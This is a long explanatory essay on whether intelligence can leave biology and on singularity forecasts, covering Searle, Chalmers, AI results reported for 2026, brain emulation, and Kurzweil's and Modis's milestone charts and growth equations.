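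The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought does not consist of following explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed for a mechanical brain that works in some other way, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's neural networks are of this general kind, so his objection applies better to the hand-written programs of the 1970s. A related objection is that intelligence depends on having a body. People learn what a cup is partly by picking cups up, and a system that has only read about cups might never quite understand them. But a robot has a body too, and Chalmers supposes that an emulated brain would have artificial eyes, ears and limbs in a physical or virtual world. So the objection, if correct, counts against minds without bodies, whatever they are made of.

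### Searle's room and Kurzweil's reply

The philosopher John Searle separated capacity from experience more sharply than most of his opponents did. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he distinguished "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind, from "strong AI", which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things, and he objected only to strong AI.

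Searle's argument is the Chinese room, which he set out again in Scientific American in 1990. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book that tells him how to match symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rules to pass back answers. The rule book is the program and Searle is the computer. With good enough rules, his answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

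Reviewing a book by Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books in 1999, Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers "both can and will do everything he says they can", but argued that this had no bearing on consciousness. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second, but in Searle's view it did not know that its symbols stood for chess pieces. He wrote that a perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza, and that a simulation of a conscious brain need not be conscious either.

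The comparison with digestion works for some properties but not others. Chalmers observes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. He calls properties of the second kind *organisational invariants*, because anything with the right organisation has them. Many intellectual capacities are clearly of this kind. A simulated calculation still gives the right sum, and a chess move chosen by a simulated player can still win a real game. The comparison is therefore a poor objection to machines having such capacities, which Searle had already conceded they could have. Experience might be like either the rainstorm or the computer, and the comparison doesn't show which.

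Kurzweil answered Searle in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the man in the room is only the central processing unit, and that the understanding is spread across the whole program and the billions of notes the man would need to make. As Kurzweil put it, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." In another letter to the magazine, *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Hans Moravec (1999) estimated that a person working by hand might need 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He located the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper.

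Searle replied that neither the man nor the whole computer can get from the shapes of the symbols to their meanings. The man's ignorance alone doesn't prove the claim about the computer, since a whole can have abilities that none of its parts has, as Kurzweil's neurons show. Searle must also assume that no amount of symbol manipulation can produce meaning, which is the point in dispute. Kurzweil's argument has a similar gap. He argued that a competent questioner would soon expose a machine that did not really understand, but this treats good answers as proof of understanding, which Searle's example was meant to challenge.

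Moravec's position also implies that a rock could contain a mind. If a mind is a pattern that an observer can find in a machine's activity, then an observer using a complicated enough interpretation could find one in a rock's jostling particles. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam both raised this objection, and Moravec accepted the conclusion, adding that such minds would be beyond our reach. The objection is weaker against Chalmers's version, which requires parts that actually cause one another to change in the right way, a much harder condition for a rock to meet.

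Searle did not think that minds had to be made of neurons. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books about a review of Penrose, he denied ever having said that transistors rule out consciousness. He thought an artificial brain with a different chemistry could be conscious if it had a real brain's power to cause consciousness, but he denied that a program alone could produce conscious experience.

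### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers's main argument that experience can exist outside biology is a thought experiment. Tiny robots replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts. Each part responds to every input exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Someone who said they were conscious at the start will still say so when no neurons are left.

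Experience might disappear suddenly at a single replacement. Chalmers finds this the least plausible outcome, because the robots could replace the crucial part in ten smaller steps, then divide the crucial step again, until a whole mind depended on some minute component. Experience might instead fade gradually. At some point the person might see only in black and white while describing the colours of a sunset and sincerely believing nothing had changed. Chalmers doubts that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that experience most likely stays throughout, which would make it an organisational invariant.

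Carrying out the operation would not settle the question. The new parts guarantee that the patient would report feeling the same in all three cases, so the report would not be evidence for any of them. The argument depends on finding the first two outcomes incredible. Someone who thinks that neurons produce experience and electronics do not should expect it to fade, and can accept that the patient would still report feeling the same. Chalmers predicts that most people would stop worrying once friends and relatives with partly replaced brains were behaving normally. He may be right, but this is a prediction about what people would believe.

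Another objection is that the replacement parts may be impossible to make. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a recent form of *biological naturalism*, the view that consciousness is a biological phenomenon. He links consciousness to the way living things maintain and regulate themselves, and he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what a neuron computes from its chemistry and metabolism. A perfect substitute for a neuron might have to resemble a living cell so closely that using it would hardly count as leaving biology. One can reply that the substitute only has to reproduce the neuron's effects on the rest of the brain, but nobody knows how many of those there are. Seth's objection, like Searle's, mostly concerns experience, so on his view a machine could be extremely capable and still feel nothing.

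Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but adds that nobody knows how neurons could be either. Without a known difference between them, he thinks the default should be that both can be conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already questioned this style of reasoning in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He said he could not name anything that would make brain uploading a mistake, but that the lack of a known counterargument means less the further off the technology is. He was also scornful of Searle, and thought machines that asked for rights "with originality, humor, and wit" should get them.

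### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Evidence can now partly replace thought experiments in judging what nonbiological systems are capable of. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for more than 150 years when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026 that he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

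The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

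Alpöge had the initial idea for the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and guided the work, so the proof shows what a person and an AI can do together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what AI can do on its own. Also in October, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (*Quanta Magazine*, 2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Nobody has yet done this for the proof of the full hypothesis.

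Few experts expected this so soon. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that five weeks earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had said the problem needed something beyond current AI. In 2008 Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour.

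The result is especially awkward for Penrose, because his case that human insight goes beyond computation rests on mathematics. It does not refute the argument from Gödel's theorem, since the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable within a formal system. But it does show that computers can contribute to the most difficult mathematics, whatever non-algorithmic processes may exist in the brain, and the theorem is true regardless of how Claude found the proof or whether Claude understood it. Searle could accept all of this without changing his mind. Zador even compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves, and reports that mathematicians have so far found no new branch of mathematics in the proof.

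The same generation of models still makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. On a stricter measure, the chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, the five averaged 86 percent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent. If mistakes occurred independently, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61 percent of the time. The models did better than this because their mistakes were concentrated in certain questions.

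People working with pen and paper answered 91 percent correctly when they tried one question from each group. This can't be compared directly with the models' 86 percent, because these people weren't asked for 16 correct answers. The choice of questions also affected both scores, since the researchers removed questions that more than one person in four got wrong and kept only those that at least one AI model had already failed.

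People and models struggled with different tasks, which is more informative than their total scores. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76 percent) and best on questions about images (84 percent). The models' scores on the final questions were highest in mathematics, at 98 percent, and lowest on images, at 83 percent. Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, most often because they misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. More time to reason hardly helped with this. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its score on the 16-answer measure rose from 55 to 98 percent in mathematics, but only from 67 to 70 percent on images.

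Someone who thinks that intelligence needs a body could reasonably point to these results, since animals that move around get constant practice at judging where things are. But AI models are getting better at this without bodies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31 percent on the image questions under the strict measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90 percent. The proof and the exam strongly support premise 3 for many intellectual capacities. They also suggest that intelligence in another material need not have the same strengths and weaknesses as ours. A system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis may still miscount coffee mugs, so "human-level" describes it poorly.

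### Building, copying and merging

All of this evidence comes from building new minds, which is only one of three ways for intelligence to leave biology. The others are copying existing minds into computers and merging people with machines. Building a new mind requires no knowledge of any particular brain and doesn't transfer anyone's existing mind. Copying and merging are supposed to carry existing people over, which raises the question of whether the result would be the same person.

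Chalmers describes a way to copy a brain in which technicians freeze it, slice it into thin layers, record every neuron and connection, and load the record into a computer model. Even if the copy is conscious, it may not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who is identical to him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone kills Chalmers, the twin's survival does not save him. Having the same organisation is therefore not enough to make someone the same person.

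Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, first suggests that he is a pattern that persists while the matter in his body changes. But if someone copied that pattern while he slept, he would not agree to let them destroy the original. Gradually replacing his body would have the same result as copying him and destroying the original, so he reasons that it must also end him. Yet his body already replaces much of its matter all the time, which would mean that he is constantly ending. He leaves the puzzle unsolved. His reasoning assumes that two processes with the same result must have the same effect on the person, which is doubtful. Gradual replacement may be preferable to copying because it never produces two people with a claim to be Kurzweil.

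Both routes depend on knowing far more about the brain than anyone does now. In 2005 Kurzweil forecast that people would understand every region of the brain in detail within two decades. One of the essays in the collection allows 30 years for a complete map and mathematical models of every region, which he called conservative. The two-decade forecast was wrong by a wide margin. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains roughly 500 million connections and is about a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

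A wiring diagram also falls well short of an emulation, because it does not fully show how strongly each connection acts or how learning changes it. Still, in 2024 researchers used the fly's wiring to build a simple computer model that correctly predicted which neurons would respond to the taste of sugar. This is a real step towards emulation, but the model reproduces only a small part of what the fly's very small brain does.

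Brain–computer interfaces have made more practical progress, mainly in medicine. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a system using 256 electrodes in the brain of a man with motor neurone disease could turn his attempts to speak into text with about 97 percent of the words correct. The company Neuralink said in September 2025 that twelve people had its implants, which have about a thousand electrodes each. Kurzweil's merger would need billions of robots the size of blood cells inside the brain, which would add thinking capacity as well as read signals. He cites implants for Parkinson's disease as an early example. These implants send electrical pulses that change the activity of surviving cells. Contrary to his description, they do not replace the neurons the disease destroys.

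In his 1999 letter, Kurzweil said his primary thesis was that people would learn to organise computing power by reverse engineering the human brain. AI developers reached the capabilities of 2026 mostly without doing so. His mistake about neuroscience therefore made little difference to the first route, but it leaves the other two far behind.

If merging becomes possible, it may not remain a separate route for long. Kurzweil expected the nonbiological part of our intelligence to be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century, according to The Kurzweil Library's chapter. The biological part of such a mind would contribute almost nothing to its thinking. Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. A person who had merged to this extent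 would face the same question about survival as someone whose brain had been copied.

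## The chart of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines within decades, partly because he thinks the history of life and technology has been speeding up. His best-known evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a *milestone*, an event that someone has picked as a turning point in the history of the universe, life or technology. The points lie close to a straight line from the origin of life to the personal computer. Kurzweil takes this to mean that biological evolution and human technology are one accelerating process.

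### How the chart works

The chart appears in The Kurzweil Library's chapter. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The origin of life is near the top left, two billion years before the next milestone. The personal computer is near the bottom right, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step changes the number of years by a factor of ten. On an ordinary axis, if four billion years took up a metre, the 5,000 years since the invention of writing would take up about a thousandth of a millimetre.

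The line slopes down because the waits between milestones get shorter towards the present. If milestones had come at a steady pace, say one every million years, the line would be flat.

But the wait between one milestone and the next cannot be longer than the time since the earlier one, because both have already happened. This sets an upper limit on where each point can fall. A point can lie far below that limit only if two milestones came close together a long time ago. People who write lists seldom include such pairs, because two events a few million years apart in the distant past tend to look like one.

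Kurzweil acknowledges that the first version of the chart reflects his own view of which events mattered. To show that the line does not depend on his choices, he plots fifteen lists together, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists disagree about events and dates, which thickens the line, but they all slope the same way. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but it does not address the possibility that people in general pick events in a way that produces such a line.

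### Twenty-eight turning points

Kurzweil took these data from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who thinks the singularity will not happen. Modis (2012) acknowledges their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. The data came from fifteen lists containing 302 milestones, but only twelve of the lists were independent. One list had no dates when he received it, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered everything from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with dates, while most of the others kept to their compilers' specialities.

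Modis sorted the 302 milestones by date, found that they fell into 28 clusters, and treated each cluster as a single milestone. His final list begins with the Big Bang and ends in 1995 with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The milestones' ages shrink by a similar proportion at most steps. In 22 of the 27, the later milestone is between 40 and 65 percent as old as the one before it.

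Some of this regularity comes from the method. Modis sorted the milestones into time intervals that get wider further back, so events in the distant past had to be much further apart to count separately. One cluster, which he dates to 430 million years ago, combines events spread over more than 200 million years: the sudden appearance of most animal body plans, the first land plants, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. The 223 years before 2000 contain four clusters.

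The list also narrows its subject as it approaches the present, moving from the universe to our galaxy and planet, then to animals, mammals and apes, and finally to human civilisations. It includes the first orangutan and *Proconsul*, an extinct ape. Someone interested in beetles would probably have left both out and found plenty of other important events to include. Narrowing the subject in this way would make milestones crowd together even if nothing had sped up.

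### From waiting times to amounts of change

To forecast the next milestones, Modis needed a number for how much each one had changed the world. He reasoned that a milestone is more important if it brings more change, and also if the world it creates lasts longer before the next upheaval:

importance = change × time to the next milestone

He then assumed that his 28 milestones, being the most important events of all, were about equally important. If each has an importance of 1, this gives

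change = 1 ÷ time to the next milestone

The milestone that Modis dates to 1950 combines the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy. The next milestone came 45 years later, so the change for the 1950 milestone is 1/45, or about 0.022 in his arbitrary units. The milestone after the first multicellular life came 570 million years later, so by this measure the events around 1950 changed the world nearly 13 million times as much as the first multicellular life did.

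This figure is the ratio of two waiting times, not a measurement of change, so it shows only that recent milestones are closer together. The assumption of equal importance is also doubtful. The world's highest mountains have similar heights because height has a practical limit, but there is no such limit on how much more one historical event can matter than another. If importance were proportional to the wait that followed, every milestone would have brought the same amount of change and Modis's curve would be flat.

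Another odd consequence of the measure is that a milestone's change depends on when the next milestone occurs. Modis had forecast that AI would arrive in 2033, but he later decided that it had arrived in 2023. This shortened the wait after the internet from 38 years to 28, which raised the change due to the internet by about a third.

### Two forecasts and one new milestone

Modis fitted two curves to these amounts of change. In the exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before. The other fit uses the bell-shaped slope of an S-curve, so change per milestone grows almost exponentially at first, peaks in the mid-1990s and then declines. Because change is 1 divided by the wait, each curve gives dates for future milestones.

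| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

The fit is exponential only when change is counted by milestones, and is hyperbolic when measured in years, because each wait between milestones is less than half as long as the last. The fit predicts a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later.

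The same 28 points support both a runaway and a slowdown. Sandberg lists Kurzweil and Modis under different meanings of "singularity", with Kurzweil under accelerating change and Modis under the inflexion point where acceleration ends. Modis preferred the S-curve, mainly because he thinks all natural growth eventually levels off. The S-curve also fitted the milestones slightly better, but he called that a weak argument.

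The forecast is weak because it relies heavily on the last wait between milestones. The two waits before the internet were 50 and 45 years, whereas the exponential pattern would have made the second about half as long as the first. But the personal computer is a plausible addition to Modis's list, since Kurzweil's own chart includes it, fourteen years before the Web. Adding it at about 1976 would split the 45 years into waits of 26 and 19, which would remove the slowdown and change the forecast.

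The exponential forecast has failed. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), Modis wrote that nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy had happened in 25 years, although the exponential fit had predicted five such milestones. He alone judged what counted, but nobody could seriously claim that such events were arriving every six days. He kept his forecast of a milestone in 2033 and suggested that AI might be part of it, along with robotics, nanotechnology and a human mission to Mars.

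Three years later, Modis decided that AI had already arrived. His *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a new set of 128 milestones, which form 14 clusters from the domestication of fire to AI in 2023. He reused Sagan's list and two others, one of which he had helped to write. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, and in the end four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two extra milestones. He took another 25 from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. ChatGPT's suggestions are not very independent evidence, since it learned what counts as important from human writing.

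Some of the dates moved a long way between the two versions. The 2012 list has *Homo sapiens* appearing 555,000 years ago and people domesticating fire 325,000 years ago. In the new list, fire comes first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* follows about 267,000 years ago. Modis considers the new results largely compatible with the old ones and finds this encouraging. But if the curve hardly changes when its events swap places, it can't depend much on what happened at those times.

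AI arrived 14 years after the exponential fit's first new milestone and ten years before the S-curve's, so its date fits neither of the old forecasts well. The S-curve did better because it predicted one milestone in this period, not an unlimited number. But AI came sooner than the S-curve predicted, and the latest waits between milestones, now 55, 44 and 28 years in the revised list, are still getting shorter. The comparison also depends heavily on how one dates AI. Modis chose the year when society began to feel its effects. Counting from the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks would put AI only three years from the exponential fit's date.

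On the revised curve, the next comparable milestone falls around 2050 to 2052, and the one after that between 2085 and 2092. The peak has moved from the mid-1990s to roughly 2016, three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI. Both times, Modis found that the greatest change in history fell near the date of his latest data. The new forecast will not be easy to test. If AI transforms mathematics or medicine in the next few years, he could treat that as a new milestone or add it to the AI cluster, and only the first choice would count against the curve.

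### A line that always ends now

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, raised a more basic objection in *The Technium*, his online book in progress. He argued that any graph with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity at time zero, the present. Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before the present, but Kevin Drum, a blogger for the *Washington Monthly*, had already extended it to the present, with odd results.

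To illustrate his point, suppose important events have always happened at the same rate, but people remember only one from each tenfold stretch of time.

| Years before the chart was drawn | Years until the next remembered event |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 900,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 90,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
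| 100 | 90 |

The wait for the next event is always 90 percent of the time from each event to the present. The points therefore form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, even though history in this example has not sped up. If the line continues, the wait shrinks to nothing on the day someone draws the chart, whether in 1500, 2000 or 3000.

Kelly overstated when he said that *any* such graph would do this, because evenly spaced events give a flat line. But a short list that covers all of history can hardly be evenly spaced. At one event per century, a billion years would need ten million entries. Anyone who cuts that list to 28 and includes both the first animals and the internet will end up with something like the table above.

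In a 2005 reply to Drum in the *Washington Monthly*, Kurzweil agreed that it is "not valid to extend the line". A logarithmic axis of time before the present never reaches the present, let alone the future. He said he had used the chart only to show past acceleration. To look ahead, he would use an ordinary time axis and measures such as how long new communication technologies took to reach mass use. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) added that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity.

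Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045 does not seem to come from the chart. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument and finds that it rests largely on the falling price of computer hardware and a guess about how much computing it would take to transform society. Kelly's objection therefore doesn't affect the date, but it is still a problem for what Kurzweil does use the chart for, since the imaginary history in the table would also seem to have accelerated.

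### A chart drawn in 1500

If memory produces the line, people in earlier centuries should have been able to draw it too. An educated European in 1500 might have listed the fall of Rome (1,024 years earlier), the Black Death (153 years), the printing press (about 50 years) and Columbus's first voyage (8 years). The gaps between these events are roughly 870, 100 and 40 years. On Kurzweil's axes, the events form a fairly straight line that ends in 1500.

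Modis's list keeps the fall of Rome, combines the printing press and the discovery of the New World into one milestone, and leaves out the Black Death. Counting back from 1500, his list has one milestone at 39 years and the next at 940 years, a gap where his usual spacing would put about three more. Those centuries may have been uneventful, with history speeding up towards our time rather than towards 1500, or we may have forgotten most of what people in 1500 thought important. Comparing lists written in different centuries would be a better test than adding more lists from our own.

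The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had already made a similar argument, although he had his own accelerating list. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he arranges human history in steps that halve in length and converge on 2040. The steps start 512 lifetimes of 80 years before that date, when modern humans began to spread from Africa. Agriculture comes at 128 lifetimes, writing at 64, the ancient Greeks at 32, the first commercial computers at one, and the Web and personal computers at half a lifetime, in 2000. The next step was due in 2020, three years before Modis's date for AI and closer to it than either of Modis's own forecasts.

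Schmidhuber warned his readers not to take the list too seriously. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the convergence, so he might have noticed the patterns that suited him and ignored others. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who dated Western printing to 1444, the European discovery of America to 48 years later and the Reformation to 24 years after that. The remaining intervals of 12, 6, 3 years and so on would add up to another 24 years, so the historian could have predicted that history would converge in about 1540.

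Schmidhuber suggested that individuals and societies might give equal space in memory to stretches of time that double in length as they go back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much attention as the period from four to eight. This would produce the straight line without any acceleration. The guess is plausible, but he offered no experiments to support it.

Modis had the same worry. He ended his 2012 chapter with an afterthought, which he says the editor strongly opposed, asking whether the crowding might be "simply a matter of perception". Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that people a thousand years from now would remember Facebook. He thought fading memory could explain the whole exponential pattern by itself.

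By 2025 Modis was more confident. He now argued that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, a period too short for much forgetting. The second point is reasonable, but it means the forecasts depend mostly on a few intervals between milestones, and Schmidhuber's historian made the same kind of mistake with only three events in about 70 years. The new list also suggests that recency still matters, since its last milestone is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

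### One formula from two lists

Other people have found the milestone pattern more convincing because two independent lists produce almost the same formula. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divides 1 by each waiting time to get a rate of milestones per year. For Modis's list, as Kurzweil used it, the best fit in year t is

rate = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − t)

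The curve gives a rate of about one milestone per century at 200 years before 2029, and about one per millennium at 2,000 years before. It is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029, and Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential.

He then did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov worked in Moscow and Modis in Geneva, neither knew about the other's project, and they shared no sources. Panov's list has 20 entries to Modis's 27, and only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date in both. Yet the best fit to Panov's list is 1.886 ÷ (2027 − t), apart from a tiny difference in the exponent. Each formula accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variation in its list. Korotayev had been sceptical of both lists and still had many complaints about how their makers chose and dated the milestones, but the agreement between the formulas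 persuaded him that the pattern was real.

The agreement shows that the curve doesn't depend on one person's taste. But both men drew up their lists at about the same time, so they would share any bias towards recent events. Schmidhuber's idea about memory also predicts the formula. If each remembered event is half as old as the one before, the wait between them is half the earlier one's age, and the rate is 2 ÷ (now − t). The main difference from Korotayev's formula is that his has 2029 instead of "now". For events more than a thousand years old, that shift of about 29 years changes the rate by less than 3 percent, so the evidence for 2029 comes almost entirely from the last few milestones.

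The 99.9 percent fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because the rates cover about eight powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale that long, points that typically missed the line by a factor of 1.5 would still give a fit of about 99 percent.

Panov's own analysis of his list put the singularity in 2004, and Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, had arrived at 1981. All four dates are within about thirty years of when their authors were writing, as one would expect if the present determines where the curve ends.

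Korotayev reads the date around 2029 as a turning point after which change slows down, not as the start of a technological takeoff, and he thinks the slowdown has probably already begun. His main reason is that world population grew along a similar hyperbola for many centuries and then stopped following it in the early 1970s. Population is better evidence than milestones in one respect, because counting people doesn't require judging which ones are important enough to include.

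### Measuring energy instead of choosing events

Chaisson, the physicist who expects superintelligence without any break in history, proposes measuring complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. This quantity does not depend on anyone's memory. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) puts stars and galaxies at between 0.01 and 100 ergs per second per gram, and plants and animals at between 1,000 and 100,000, so a houseplant uses more energy per gram than the Sun. For human societies, he also gives the figures as energy per person.

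| Society | Years ago | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines (early human relatives) | 3 million | 2,000 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 | 4,000 |
| Farmers | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Early industrial societies | 200 | 35,000 |
| World average today | 0 | 55,000 |

These are rounded estimates, but they show a clear acceleration. Energy use took 2.7 million years to double at first. Between the next rows of the table, the average doubling time falls to about 180,000 years, then about 6,300, and finally about 300. Long averages can hide short bursts of growth, but growth must still have been far slower for almost all of the last three million years. At one doubling every 300 years, the entire rise since the australopithecines would have taken less than 1,500 years.

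This is better evidence of acceleration than any list of milestones, at least for humans, but it is weaker evidence that biology and technology share one curve. Chaisson plots each kind of system at the time it first appeared, so someone still has to choose which systems represent each period. Energy use is also a poor guide to intelligence. Nobody thinks people in developed countries are five times as intelligent as the world average, though they use nearly five times as much energy, at 265,000 kilocalories a day.

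Chaisson does not use his figures to predict a date. He considers forecasting mostly guesswork and thinks chance plays too large a part in evolution for anyone to predict particular events. He does think that new forms of complexity will inevitably emerge, and that some may eventually replace humans and their tools as the most complex systems known.

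## The law of accelerating returns and the record of computing

Computing allows a fairer test of acceleration than milestones do, because engineers can measure how many calculations a machine performs and what it costs. Computing also matters more to Kurzweil's forecasts, which rest mainly on the falling price of hardware. He explains both the milestones and the computing record by the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage produces the tools for the next.

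### Better tools, more money and new methods

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each generation of tools helps produce the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design their replacements. He sees the same pattern in biology. DNA gave evolution a better way to record its experiments, and the animal body plans that appeared more than 500 million years ago gave it a framework for developing organs such as the brain.

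As computers become cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving them, and Kurzweil thinks this spending helps raise the growth rate of computing power.

Kurzweil accepts that progress with any particular method follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. He counts five methods so far in computing: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. He argues that inventors switch to a new method when the old one nears its limits, so the successive S-curves form a continuing exponential. Critics often compare technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that innovation depends on the knowledge already gained and on the variety of the surroundings, and that neither runs out as food does.

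Nobody seriously disputes that better tools help to make better tools, or that success attracts money. The weakest step is the switch to a new method, because a suitable one may not exist, or nobody may pay for it. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft, for example, dates from 1976, and airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s. Kurzweil applies the law to all technology, but it is most likely to hold in information technology, where he says it can be measured precisely.

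### Why the growth might be doubly exponential

Kurzweil turned the feedback from tools and money into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power. This gives

W′ = c·W

where W′ is the speed at which knowledge grows and c is a constant. Growth is then exponential, as in Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. (Moore put the interval at one year in 1965 and two years in 1975.)

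But Kurzweil had plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the doubling time was shrinking. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He therefore added N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially at a rate n:

W′ = c·N·W, with N = N₀·e^(nt)

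Dividing both sides by W gives the proportional growth rate of knowledge, c·N₀·e^(nt), which now rises exponentially. Adding up this growth from time 0 gives

W = W₀·exp[(c·N₀/n)·(e^(nt) − 1)]

This growth is *doubly exponential* because the exponent itself contains an exponential. If knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year, while spending grows at 5 percent, knowledge reaches 31 after 20 years and about 354,000 after 40. With constant spending, it would reach only 7.4 and 55. Doubly exponential growth is still finite at every date.

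The essay gives a simplified solution in which the exponent grows only with the square of time, and Sandberg repeats it. This growth is slower than doubly exponential, and the solution does not satisfy the equation. The error hardly matters in practice, because the formula Kurzweil fitted to his data is doubly exponential.

Sandberg raises a more serious problem. Kurzweil assumes that spending, N, rises at a fixed rate however useful computers become. It isn't clear why it should, especially since Kurzweil himself argues that success attracts resources. If N were proportional to knowledge, W, the equation would become W′ = k·W², with k a constant, and growth would be hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date. The formula would still do so if spending grew only as the tenth root of knowledge, which would make φ 1.1.

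Kurzweil resisted this conclusion in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes. He found it hard to justify raising knowledge to a power greater than 1, and suggested multiplying it by its own logarithm instead. His example was a network whose value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, giving a total value of n·log n. Under this assumption knowledge grows doubly exponentially, but raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings back the infinity. Kurzweil rejected faster growth partly because he thought infinite knowledge was unlikely, though a formula that predicts infinity can be accurate for a long time before it breaks down.

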